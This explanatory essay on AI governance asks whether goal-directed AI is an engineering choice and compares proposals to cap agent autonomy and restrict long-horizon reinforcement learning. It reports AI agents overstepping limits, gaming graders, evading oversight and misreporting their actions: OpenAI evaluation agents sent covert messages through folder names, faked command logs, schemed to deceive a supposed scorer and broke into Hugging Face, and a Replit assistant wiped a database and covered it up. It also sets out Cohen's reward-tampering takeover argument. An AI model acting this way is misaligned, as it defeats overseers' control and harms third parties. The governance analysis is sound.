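# What follows for AI governance if goal-directed AI is an engineering choice

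## What changes if AI need not be goal-directed

Goal-directed AI favours actions because they lead to a particular outcome. A program that plays chess to win is goal-directed. So is a system that, when told to cut a company's computing bill, works through the company's servers until the bill falls. Many arguments about the danger of advanced AI assume that it will be goal-directed. In these arguments, a machine far cleverer than people pursues some goal, and the worry is that the goal is slightly wrong.

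Some researchers doubt that AI must be goal-directed. If AI systems pursue goals only because people train and deploy them that way, then governments and companies could also choose not to build them that way. They could forgo fully autonomous agents, which are AI systems that can act and extend what they do without a person approving or limiting their steps. They could restrict training that rewards a system for results many steps after its actions. Or they could favour systems that predict and explain but do not act. All three policies depend on goal-directedness being an engineering choice, so that claim needs examining before anyone adopts them.

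### What agency consists of

LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI designs, treats agency as a combination of properties. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, lists them as intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence means gaining and using knowledge efficiently, through learning, memory and reasoning. Affordances are the actions open to a system. For example, a kitchen scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the world over another, all else being equal. Each property comes in degrees, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

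A system can be strongly goal-directed and still be able to do very little. A chess app on a phone directs every calculation toward winning, but it can only propose moves and has no information about the world beyond the board.

Goal-directedness is the hardest component to define, and Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. If its developers score it only on the probability it gives to the correct category, training moves its predictions only towards what the data show. If they instead give one category double weight, the program will lean towards that category for a reason that is not in the data, and this lean is a preference. A language model that has learned only to match the statistics of human text resembles the first classifier, though developers can easily give it goals afterwards.

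Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of intelligence, goals or affordances greatly reduces the risk. A highly intelligent system with goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with wide affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. The first case requires a system with no affordances at all, since even text on a screen can persuade the person reading it. The breakdown is still useful for governance, because a policy could limit goals and affordances without restricting intelligence, the component nearly everybody wants from AI.

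### Two explanations of why AI would have goals

The older explanation is mathematical. If a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink they like better, a trader can repeatedly lead them through all three swaps and collect three pence each time. According to coherence arguments, which generalise this example, an agent that breaks certain rules of consistency will follow a strategy that some other strategy beats. The best-known theorem in this area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns choices between lotteries, such as an even chance of outcome A or outcome B. If an agent's preferences between lotteries obey a short list of axioms, then there is a utility function u that gives each outcome x a number, and the agent always picks the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of p(x)·u(x) over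 all outcomes, where p(x) is the probability of x.

The argument then extends to superintelligence. People could not exploit a machine much cleverer than themselves, because it would find and fix the weakness, so it would look to them like an expected utility maximiser. Human values are complex, and a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function would drive the world towards something nobody wants. On this view, everything about the machine except its utility function follows from mathematics, and AI safety consists entirely of getting that function right.

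In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted the coherence theorems but rejected the inference that they imply goal-directed behaviour. Any agent has a policy, the rule that fixes which action a it takes after each history of events h. If a utility function U(h, a) equals 1 when the policy picks a after h, and 0 otherwise, the agent maximises U perfectly whatever it does. Even a robot that only twitches maximises such a function, and nobody can exploit it, since it is hard to see it as having preferences at all. A summary by the research group AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, agrees that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and so does not logically require goals. The theorems constrain behaviour more if utility depends only on the state of the world at a given moment and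 not on the history that led there, but they do not require an AI system to have preferences of that form.

Shah argued in 2019 that if mathematics implies that every superintelligence has goals, the only way to make one safe is to give it good goals. But if AI will have goals because people put them there, people could look for ways to build AI that does the useful things goal-directed AI does without being goal-directed. He thought nobody knew enough to rule out such a system, though he did not claim to know how to build one.

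Shah also thought that people would build goal-directed systems by default. The simplest reason is economic efficiency, since people have goals and want machines that advance them. This only requires the person and the machine together to pursue the goal. A manager could set a task each morning, and the AI could plan no further than the evening. But the more intelligent the machine, the more its owner gains by letting it make the decisions. Goal-directed search also finds solutions that people would not have thought of, such as the 37th move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in a game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. And reinforcement learning (RL), training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely, seemed to him the most promising way to exceed human performance. RL is formulated mathematically as maximising total reward over time, which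 is close to a definition of pursuing a goal.

Shah found two other arguments for goal-directed AI less convincing. The first is that humans and animals, the only generally intelligent agents anyone has seen, pursue goals. But evolution produced them by blind search, and engineers can use other methods. Some people also argue that a goal makes a system predictable, just as a spectator can foresee that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without foreseeing his moves. Shah did not think that being surer a system is dangerous was a good reason to build it.

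Of these reasons, RL has gained the most weight since Shah wrote. At the time, RL systems mostly repeated what had worked for them in training, over short episodes, and he doubted that the method would scale to tasks like running a company. He later came to think that it was more likely to scale, and that powerful systems were therefore more likely to be goal-directed. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* credited a form of RL with most of the field's progress over the previous two years.

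Some researchers think the choice is less open than Shah suggested, or not open at all. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence pushes AI towards goals even where it does not compel them. Other defenders of the older view argue that an environment that scores outcomes will eliminate any system that runs in circles, so the systems that survive training will act as if they had stable aims. That forecast is hard to fault, but it depends on developers choosing to score outcomes, so the dispute is more about training methods than theorems.

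### Where agency enters a present-day system

Current AI systems acquire agency in four stages: pretraining, reinforcement learning, scaffolding and being given permissions. Bengio described the two training stages in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside companies' systems. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he uses "seeks" in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight. A system that has learned by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, which makes its behaviour predictable whether or not it has any inner experience.

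In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a vast amount of human writing, along with images and video. People with goals wrote those texts, and the model learns their patterns of goal-seeking together with the facts. Fornasiere and colleagues add that a plain text predictor will often act like an agent when its prompt sets up a goal, because it continues the text as a person with that goal would. Although this agency is imitated, the model may have to do much of a determined person's planning to predict what that person would do in an unfamiliar situation. Regulators have little to restrict at this stage, because developers don't decide to add goals and couldn't remove them from human writing without losing the writing itself. At most, a regulator could ask developers to document their data or to label who said what in it.

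Reinforcement learning (RL) contributes more, and Bengio divides it into three regimes. Reasoning training has the model produce a private "chain of thought" before it answers problems with checkable solutions. Agentic training teaches it to use software tools and deal with people to complete tasks. Alignment training rewards it for behaviour that human raters approve of, or that other AI systems predict they would. In all three regimes, developers adjust the network step by step to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training stops, the system continues to act as if it were still being rewarded.

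The resulting goals are often vague. A model trained to please its raters, for example, can do so by flattering them or hiding information from them. This is how Bengio explains sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. He also argues that a system can come to act as if it valued its own survival, even though no developer asked for that, because staying in operation helps it reach almost any other goal. He expects larger models with longer training to be better at finding ways to reach their goals, including the wrong ones.

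When a program checks the answers, the model attempts a task hundreds of times, and training reinforces every step of each attempt that reaches the right answer, according to Hindustan Times. Because the program checks only the final answer, an attempt that reaches it by cheating is rewarded as much as one that does the work. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026) reports that Bengio links such reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

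The incident that prompted much of this writing began on 26 June 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found a way to gain administrator access to the company's internal store of reusable code. They had no tool for sending messages, so they wrote them in the names of empty folders. About 1,200 agents joined in, and Hindustan Times reports that they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. Within a day they worked out how OpenAI's software generated the answer keys to their tasks, and they spent the following days on a way to hide this from human scorers. On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and by the next afternoon another agent could run code on its servers.

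Bengio offers his explanation of such events as a set of hypotheses, and one such incident cannot separate the effect of RL from that of everything else that shaped the agents. The incident does fit what one would expect from training that rewards final outcomes. In *رفض الاستسلام الأعمى لأنظمة ذكاء اصطناعي مستقلة*, an Arabic opinion piece in the newspaper *Al Bayan*, he goes further and calls misaligned goals an inevitable result of RL. In his September post, he writes, "This outcome is not inevitable." The two statements are compatible because he thinks that misalignment follows from RL as the leading companies practise it, and that the companies could train their models differently.

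A rule could apply at this stage because developers set up RL on purpose. Someone writes the tasks and decides what counts as success, and a training run can leave records for an inspector to read. But a ban on all RL would rule out methods that produced large gains in mathematical reasoning as well as the cheating. It would also remove the alignment training that developers rely on to make models refuse dangerous requests. A sensible rule therefore has to distinguish between kinds of reward.

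Scaffolding is ordinary software added around a model after training. It feeds the model tasks, gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes another. Fornasiere and colleagues list scaffolding among the things that can easily make a predictor goal-directed. Rules can bind companies that sell agents as products, and a model's provider can set conditions on how customers use it, but it is much harder to enforce either against a programmer who writes such a loop at home.

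The last stage is granting permissions, when whoever deploys the system decides which accounts, files and money it can access. The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026) gives two examples of permissions that were too broad. In 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, was given broad access and deleted the software firm PocketOS's entire production database and its back-ups. In 2025, the coding assistant of the development platform Replit wiped a company's database during a freeze on code changes and later generated fake data to cover up errors. Someone had told the assistant about the freeze, but an instruction doesn't change what a system is able to do. If the assistant had been unable to alter the database, it could not have wiped it, even by ignoring the instruction.

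Permissions are the easiest stage to regulate because an identifiable organisation grants them and can limit them, log their use and answer for them afterwards. In Singapore, Bengio called for stronger guardrails on autonomous systems, including digital trails of what agents do and clear accountability for whoever controls them. The Hugging Face break-in shows the limit of this approach, since those agents used access that nobody had meant to give them. If training has made a system both capable and strongly goal-directed, limits on what it can access and do are only as effective as the security that enforces them.

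The view that developers choose their systems' goals also bears on who should answer for the damage those systems cause. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected to Bengio's description of agents as willing to cheat. The Indian Express article *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'* reports her view that an artefact has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and testing regime its developers chose. Describing incidents in terms of what the model "wants" makes them look like natural hazards and steers attention to technical research. Focusing on what the company did leads instead to duties to test before release and report incidents, liability for foreseeable harm, and criteria that a system must meet before its maker releases autonomous capabilities.

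Bengio and Dignum disagree less than they seem to. Bengio writes that his choice of words does not excuse developers, and he too traces the behaviour to the path companies are choosing. They differ on the remedy. Dignum's measures would work whether or not anyone can build highly capable AI without goals, while Bengio's call for a different training framework depends on that being possible.

### Three senses of "contingent"

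Saying that AI need not be goal-directed can mean that goal-directed AI is technically avoidable, that avoiding it is affordable, or that everyone could avoid it at once. Writers can switch between these meanings, which makes restraint sound easier than it is.

Goal-directedness is technically avoidable if someone could build a very capable system with little of it. Shah's argument shows that no coherence theorem rules this out, but it doesn't show how to build such a system. His example of a twitching robot supports the logical point but has no practical use. Plain text predictors are better evidence, since they exist and contain a great deal of knowledge. It remains open whether a system could match the best agents at science or engineering without having goals of its own. LawZero is attempting a non-agentic design, the Scientist AI, but its designers write that much remains to be done.

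Even if the attempt succeeds, avoiding goals might cost more than companies or governments will pay. A non-agentic system might diagnose a fault in a factory's software as well as any agent but leave the repair to a person, and many customers want to buy the repair. A developer that gave up RL altogether would also lose the gains in reasoning that came with it. Shah's partial answer to the worry about cost was that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it appears, and developers who understood this would demand less efficiency from the alternatives. PocketOS could presumably put a price on its lost database. But the people who make the decision have to bear that cost, and when the harm falls on others, they won't bear it unless the law makes them.

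Rival developers may both build goal-directed agents even when they could both afford to hold back. As an invented example, suppose two developers would each earn 90 if neither built agents and 80 if both did, after paying for the accidents. If only one built them, it would earn 120 and its rival 60. Both would earn more if neither built agents than if both did, but each earns more by building them whatever the other does, because 120 is more than 90 and 80 is more than 60. Both therefore build agents and earn 80. A better non-agentic design or a sincere wish to hold back does not change this result unless it changes the payoffs, or unless each developer can make its own restraint depend on the other's.

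How widely restraint must be adopted depends on the harm. Agents delete more databases as more companies give them broad access, so a country that limits that access can expect fewer deletions even if its neighbours do nothing. But if a single goal-directed system could do irreversible damage to everybody, restraint would fail unless every developer held back.

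## Forgoing fully autonomous agents

A ceiling on autonomy limits how much a system built on a model may do without human involvement, but doesn't restrict the model's knowledge or training. A rule that sets such a ceiling needs a measure of autonomy, a limit on that measure, someone to check whether a system exceeds the limit, and a consequence for systems that do. Researchers have proposed several measures, which often give different results for the same system.

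### Five levels of control

One proposal came from Hugging Face, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into the company's servers. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems on five levels by how much the model controls what a program does. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, as when a program prints a summary. At the second, the model picks between branches that people wrote, for example by sending a complaint to billing or to technical support. At the third, it chooses a tool and the inputs to give it. At the fourth, which the paper calls a multi-step agent, the model decides which human-written functions to run, when to run them and whether to continue. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent, the model writes new code and runs it. The paper argues that nobody should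 develop systems at this level.

The line is drawn at agents that write their own functions because when people write all the functions, they can leave out the dangerous ones. They can, for instance, block the agent from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own functions can open security holes that its developers never considered.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows with the control people give up. They collected descriptions of agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. From these they identified 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and truthfulness, and examined how greater autonomy affects each. Some risks exist at every level of autonomy because they come from the underlying model, and autonomy compounds them. A false statement that would be a single error in a chatbot can lead a multi-step agent to choose the wrong tool and spoil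 every later step. Privacy, safety and security risks all rise with autonomy, but so does usefulness, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks.

This is a reasoned survey that didn't count accidents at each level, so it supports the direction of the trend but gives little evidence of its size, or of whether the step from level four to level five is the most dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that some benefits grow with autonomy. For example, a coding agent that can run the code it writes can test its own work, and programmers plainly value that.

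Mitchell and colleagues answer two views opposed to their own. The first treats "AI agent" as a single category without levels, which they say has caused much of the confusion about what agents are. The second favours full autonomy, on the grounds that fully autonomous agents would help scientists understand human intelligence and that strong AI could offset human error and irrationality. Some supporters add that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly capable as people, would be fully autonomous by its nature and could help solve problems like climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues respond that if anyone builds such a system, people should still keep some control over it. Their answer works only if intelligence and autonomy can be separated, as Fornasiere and colleagues also assume.

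In 1980, US computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. Those people had a second, independent source to check against, but somebody who approves an agent's actions often has only the agent's own account.

### Three other yardsticks

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, measures autonomy by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who can comment, pause the work and ask for changes but may be unable to take over. The user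 is an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5.

On this view autonomy is a design decision, so a developer can use the same model and tools to build an agent at any of the five levels. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating how an agent behaves, which other developers could consult before connecting their systems to it. They don't propose banning the top level. Their definition of a user also includes other AI systems, so an agent could qualify as level 4 with another agent as its approver and no person involved. A regulator who used this scale to cap autonomy would have to require a human approver.

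Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, would instead limit the number of actions an agent can take without supervision. He reasons that developers can identify and remove single harmful actions, and that a combination of a few actions is not very different from one. But nobody can vouch for a sequence of thousands or millions of actions optimised by a capable planner, so he would prohibit such sequences. In the simplest version of the rule, if experience shows that sequences of up to T−1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take T actions in a row without supervision. The limit could then rise one action at a time as evidence came in.

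Osogami offers this as a replacement for limits based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. By this estimate, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which exceeds the threshold. But the formula omits the computation agents do while working, which gives them much of their ability. That computation is also hard to count, because many copies of an agent can work in parallel and one run can reuse another's stored results.

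An agent's actions are easier to count than its effects, because developers know which actions they have made available and the software around the model can record each one. Earlier safety research tried to score an agent's effects on its surroundings. That requires observing the surroundings, and it has worked mainly in small simulated worlds.

The count has two weaknesses. A short sequence can still be unsafe, since a single command can delete a database. Osogami's objection to counting computation also applies to his own measure, because an agent that reaches its limit can leave notes for another agent, whose count starts at zero.

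Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring three traits from a model's internal activity: how rigidly it keeps to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal after setbacks. They call the combination agency, a narrower use of the word than LawZero's. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that estimates a trait from those numbers.

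The same technique can change the trait. If h is a list of activations and v is the direction in which the trait increases, the software replaces h with h + αv. It adjusts the strength α until a second probe reads the value, between −1 and 1, that somebody has set. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". For example, an agent in a power station might run with low independence and high persistence.

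Earlier researchers used this method to read and alter a chatbot's estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested it on their three traits, and it is uncertain whether a trait as broad as persistence corresponds to one stable direction in a model. If it does, regulators could require tests before release and set both limits for each industry and an absolute ceiling above which development or deployment must stop. These tests would also be harder for an agent to pass by behaving well only when observed.

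### One coding agent, four verdicts

Suppose a company uses an agent that reads bug reports, prepares a fix, tests it and releases the new software to customers. Version A writes and runs its own code, but an engineer must approve each release. The agent takes 40 actions before it reaches that point. Version B can only combine functions that engineers have already written, including one that releases software. It takes 3,000 actions overnight with nobody watching. Suppose the limit on unsupervised actions is 100.

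| Yardstick | What it measures | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Whether the agent writes and runs new code | Level 5, above the line | Level 4, below the line |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 4, approver | Level 5, observer |
| Osogami | Actions taken without supervision | 40, permitted | 3,000, prohibited |
| Boddy and Joseph | Traits inside the model | Depends on the model | Similar to A if the model is the same |

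Version B is probably more dangerous, because a faulty release can reach customers before anyone sees it. Mitchell and colleagues' levels rank the two versions the other way round. But their written definition describes fully autonomous agents as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent that runs its own code inside a sealed environment might not count as fully autonomous. A regulator would have to choose between this reading and the stricter one, which would forbid ordinary coding assistants.

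The action count ranks the two versions sensibly, but it gives reading a file the same weight as releasing software. An agent that released a faulty update on its third action would pass. None of the four yardsticks depends directly on the permission to release, which determines whether a mistake reaches users. For an agent like this one, a rule requiring human approval for that single permission would be a better safeguard than a general score.

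### What happened in July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had narrow formal permissions. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in an isolated environment with ordinary programming tools. The agent could install software from an internal store but had no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products so it could measure the models' full ability.

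Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. They found that each agent had been instructed to use one specified flaw and warned that any other route would fail (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI also intended to prevent the agents from contacting one another.

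Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat, and the software store was one of the few outside systems they could reach.

The first warnings came well before the attack. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in the store, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team saw part of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. On-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store, and an investigation found that they had gained administrator access on 26 June. OpenAI took the store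 offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July.

Agents set up a new message board the next day. They could soon produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the supposed scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the programs that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

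Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI wrote to the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about activity inside its systems. The agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's machines nine days earlier.

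Published figures for the number of agents differ because they cover different groups. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. About 1,200 used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. At the peak, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts 700 with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. Two models were involved, and each ran as many agents at once. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released publicly.

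### Whether a ceiling would have prevented it

OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so a ceiling on products alone would not have covered it. Mitchell and colleagues' proposal would have covered it, because they object to developing fully autonomous agents at all. But ExploitGym measures whether a model can write and run attack code, which a level-four agent cannot do. A strict ban would therefore keep developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. Most regulators would probably want an exemption for safety testing, and a broad exemption would have allowed the July experiments.

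A ceiling based on what a system's designers allow may also fail to limit what its agents do. OpenAI's design did not allow contact between agents or free use of the internet. The agents contacted one another by writing messages in the store's folder names, which required no security flaw, and reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the store's software. An inspector who read the design beforehand would have found a tightly limited system.

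Limits on running time would have had more effect, because shorter runs would have ended some agents' search for a way to cheat before they found the message board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when it allowed them more reasoning, and some ran for days. It had also trained the research model to be highly persistent, one of the three traits that Boddy and Joseph want to measure.

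The agents had already got around individual limits. The agent that started the board gave its research notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents near the end of their budgets agreed to experiments that would ruin their own tasks, because the results could help the rest. A cap on unsupervised work would have to cover the whole group and everything its members could leave for one another.

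A rule requiring developers to halt a test whenever agents escaped their limits would have applied on 27 June, when the staff on duty had an alert and a broadly correct explanation of it but let the run continue. A halt alone might not have been enough, and the conditions for restarting would have mattered as much. OpenAI did stop some tests in early July, but after the restart the agents got out through a different flaw. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood how much the agents were communicating.

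OpenAI later tested some of its product safeguards. With the instructions and software from its coding product, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. These are preliminary results from a company testing its own safeguards, but they suggest that customers' agents worked under tighter limits than the more dangerous agents in the laboratory. OpenAI has since removed the software store from that research environment.

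### Rules on what agents may do

Most rules that governments have proposed for AI agents would help organisations keep track of agents and stop them, but would let whoever deploys the agents decide how autonomous they are. For example, the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill by US representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican), would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for deploying agents securely (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). Organisations would keep a continuous inventory of their agents, verify what the agents do and store logs that nobody can alter. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

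Gottheimer compares the proposal to a driver's licence for agents. He wants organisations to be able to find every agent on their networks, verify who built it and cut off its access when something looks wrong. Lawler does not want the bill to slow AI development. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* quotes him as saying "A pause is not a safeguard" and warning that American restraint would leave the country with "someone else's AI".

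The bill would have done little to prevent the July attack. OpenAI already knew it had launched the agents, and Hugging Face could not have listed another company's agents in its own inventory. Reliable logs might have shortened the nine days before anyone connected the two investigations.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer introduced the bill on 9 September, according to his office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), six days after Axios announced it. On 21 September, IANS quoted him still urging Congress to act. Other AI bills were moving slowly too. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills in a separate package had reached the House floor since a committee approved them in July. A Senate bill from Mark Warner would direct the Federal Trade Commission to create independent bodies that vet companies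 selling agents.

Singapore acted earlier, releasing its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found no other formal framework devoted to agents, including in the EU or the United States. The framework covers systems that plan across several steps to achieve a specified objective. That is a much lower threshold than the ability to write new code, and both versions of the invented coding agent would meet it. A threshold this low suits guidance on how to manage agents, but a ban that used it would cover a large share of the agents that companies now sell.

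The EU AI Act applies to agents through its general provisions. Article 14 requires the makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them in use, override their decisions and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. However, the Act largely excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 would not have applied to an internal evaluation like OpenAI's.

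### Whether people can review what agents do

Any limit on autonomy that depends on human approval works only if people can understand what they approve. Reviewing the 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged in July would take one person about 390 hours, or nearly ten working weeks, at 20 seconds each. Most of the messages were in a dense shorthand that made little sense without the surrounding work.

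The investigators had the same trouble afterwards. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. They had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which used about $400,000 worth of computing and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They write that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time they had without AI help.

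The records were not fully reliable. Some agents had found a way to run one command while the record showed another, and about 7% of the records contained such a substitution. All the cases the investigators found were small trials. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the records OpenAI gave them. The two accounts may refer to different logs. In either case, someone who relies on the agent's own record to approve an action could be approving something other than what the agent does.

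Developers have started to use another model for the first round of review. In OpenAI's coding product, an optional reviewer model examines actions that need extra permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. Users have fewer decisions to make and more time for each. But the limit on the agent's autonomy is then only as reliable as the reviewer model, because the user never considers a risk that the reviewer fails to detect.

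Supporters of limits on autonomy can reply that people do not need to read every action. An agent's permissions are much easier to observe than its intelligence, and Osogami makes a similar argument for counting actions. An inspector can list the accounts, files, network connections and money available to an agent without understanding how it reasons. Once a manager has approved that list, people can review only the few steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or releasing software.

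This reply is convincing for most business agents, since PocketOS could have kept its database without anyone studying thousands of actions. It is weaker for agents that can break into computers, because they can use access that nobody granted, as the July agents did. As agents get better at finding unknown flaws, inspectors can learn less from a list of permissions about what those agents can reach. For the most capable systems, inspectors would therefore need to measure ability after all.

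### What users would lose

The drawbacks of limiting agents' autonomy depend on where the limit is set. If agents could not run code they had written, programmers would have to test every attempt themselves and report the errors back. If people had to approve individual actions, agents could no longer work through the night. An agent that asked for 500 approvals, at 20 seconds each, would take up almost three hours of someone's day. Approving only releases might take a few minutes.

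Some of the losses would fall on people who have no easy substitute. Mitchell and colleagues mention an agent that helps a blind person through a busy staircase, and robots that defuse bombs or remove poisons. Constant requests for approval would make the staircase agent useless. A remote operator could keep control of the robots, though the work would be slower.

OpenAI considers the ability to work persistently for long periods crucial for complex tasks, but the same trait made its agents harder to contain. This conflict is sharpest in cyber defence, where OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents that need no continuous human direction. A company whose defensive agents must wait for approval would fall behind the attack. That company could approve some defensive actions in advance, such as cutting an infected machine off from the network, and keep a person in charge of any action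 that affects systems outside its own.

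## Restricting training that rewards long-term results

Limits on autonomy apply after training has given a system whatever goals it has. Governments could also act earlier and restrict the training. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science* that Bengio co-wrote, proposes this for the most capable systems. It focuses mainly on long-horizon reinforcement learning (RL), in which reward depends on results many steps after the action.

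### Why a reward maximiser gains from removing human control

Suppose a company trains a system to handle complaints and rewards it whenever a computer records a satisfied customer. Everything the system has observed is consistent with the reward coming either from satisfying customers or from the number stored in the computer. Either way, helping customers brings the most reward until the system can change the number itself.

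In an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, Cohen worked out when an agent would interfere with the source of its reward, and he explained the conditions in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. The agent must explain its surroundings at least as well as people can, and must gather information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must not rule out from the start that interfering would benefit it, and it must not lose a great deal by trying. Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent that meets these conditions would probably take over if it had a way to succeed.

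After that, the agent could set its reward to the maximum, and the only thing left to improve would be the chance that nobody ever interrupts it. The risk of interruption never falls to zero, and using more energy can always reduce it a little further. People are part of that risk because they can switch the agent off or withhold its reward. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

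The argument depends on the system being a reward maximiser. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earned reward, and a network could learn to satisfy customers without ever considering the computer that counts the satisfied customers. Cohen accepts that many people would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and that nobody knows what in human development makes them refuse. But he expects agents to perform better in a complicated world if they consider many explanations of where reward comes from, so developers who want performance will tend to build such agents. In 2024 he described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners whose abilities came from imitating human text.

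### Why tests may not reveal the danger

Safety tests usually put a system in a setting where bad behaviour can do no harm. If an agent recognises such a test, it has a reason to behave well, because developers only deploy systems that pass. Cohen expects such tests to work on weaker agents and then fail on the first one able to recognise them. By then, researchers could have years of successful trials, but those trials would be no evidence of how the new agent would behave.

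Testers could instead give the agent a real opportunity to escape, but then the test itself could cause the disaster. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, presents this as the central dilemma of testing.

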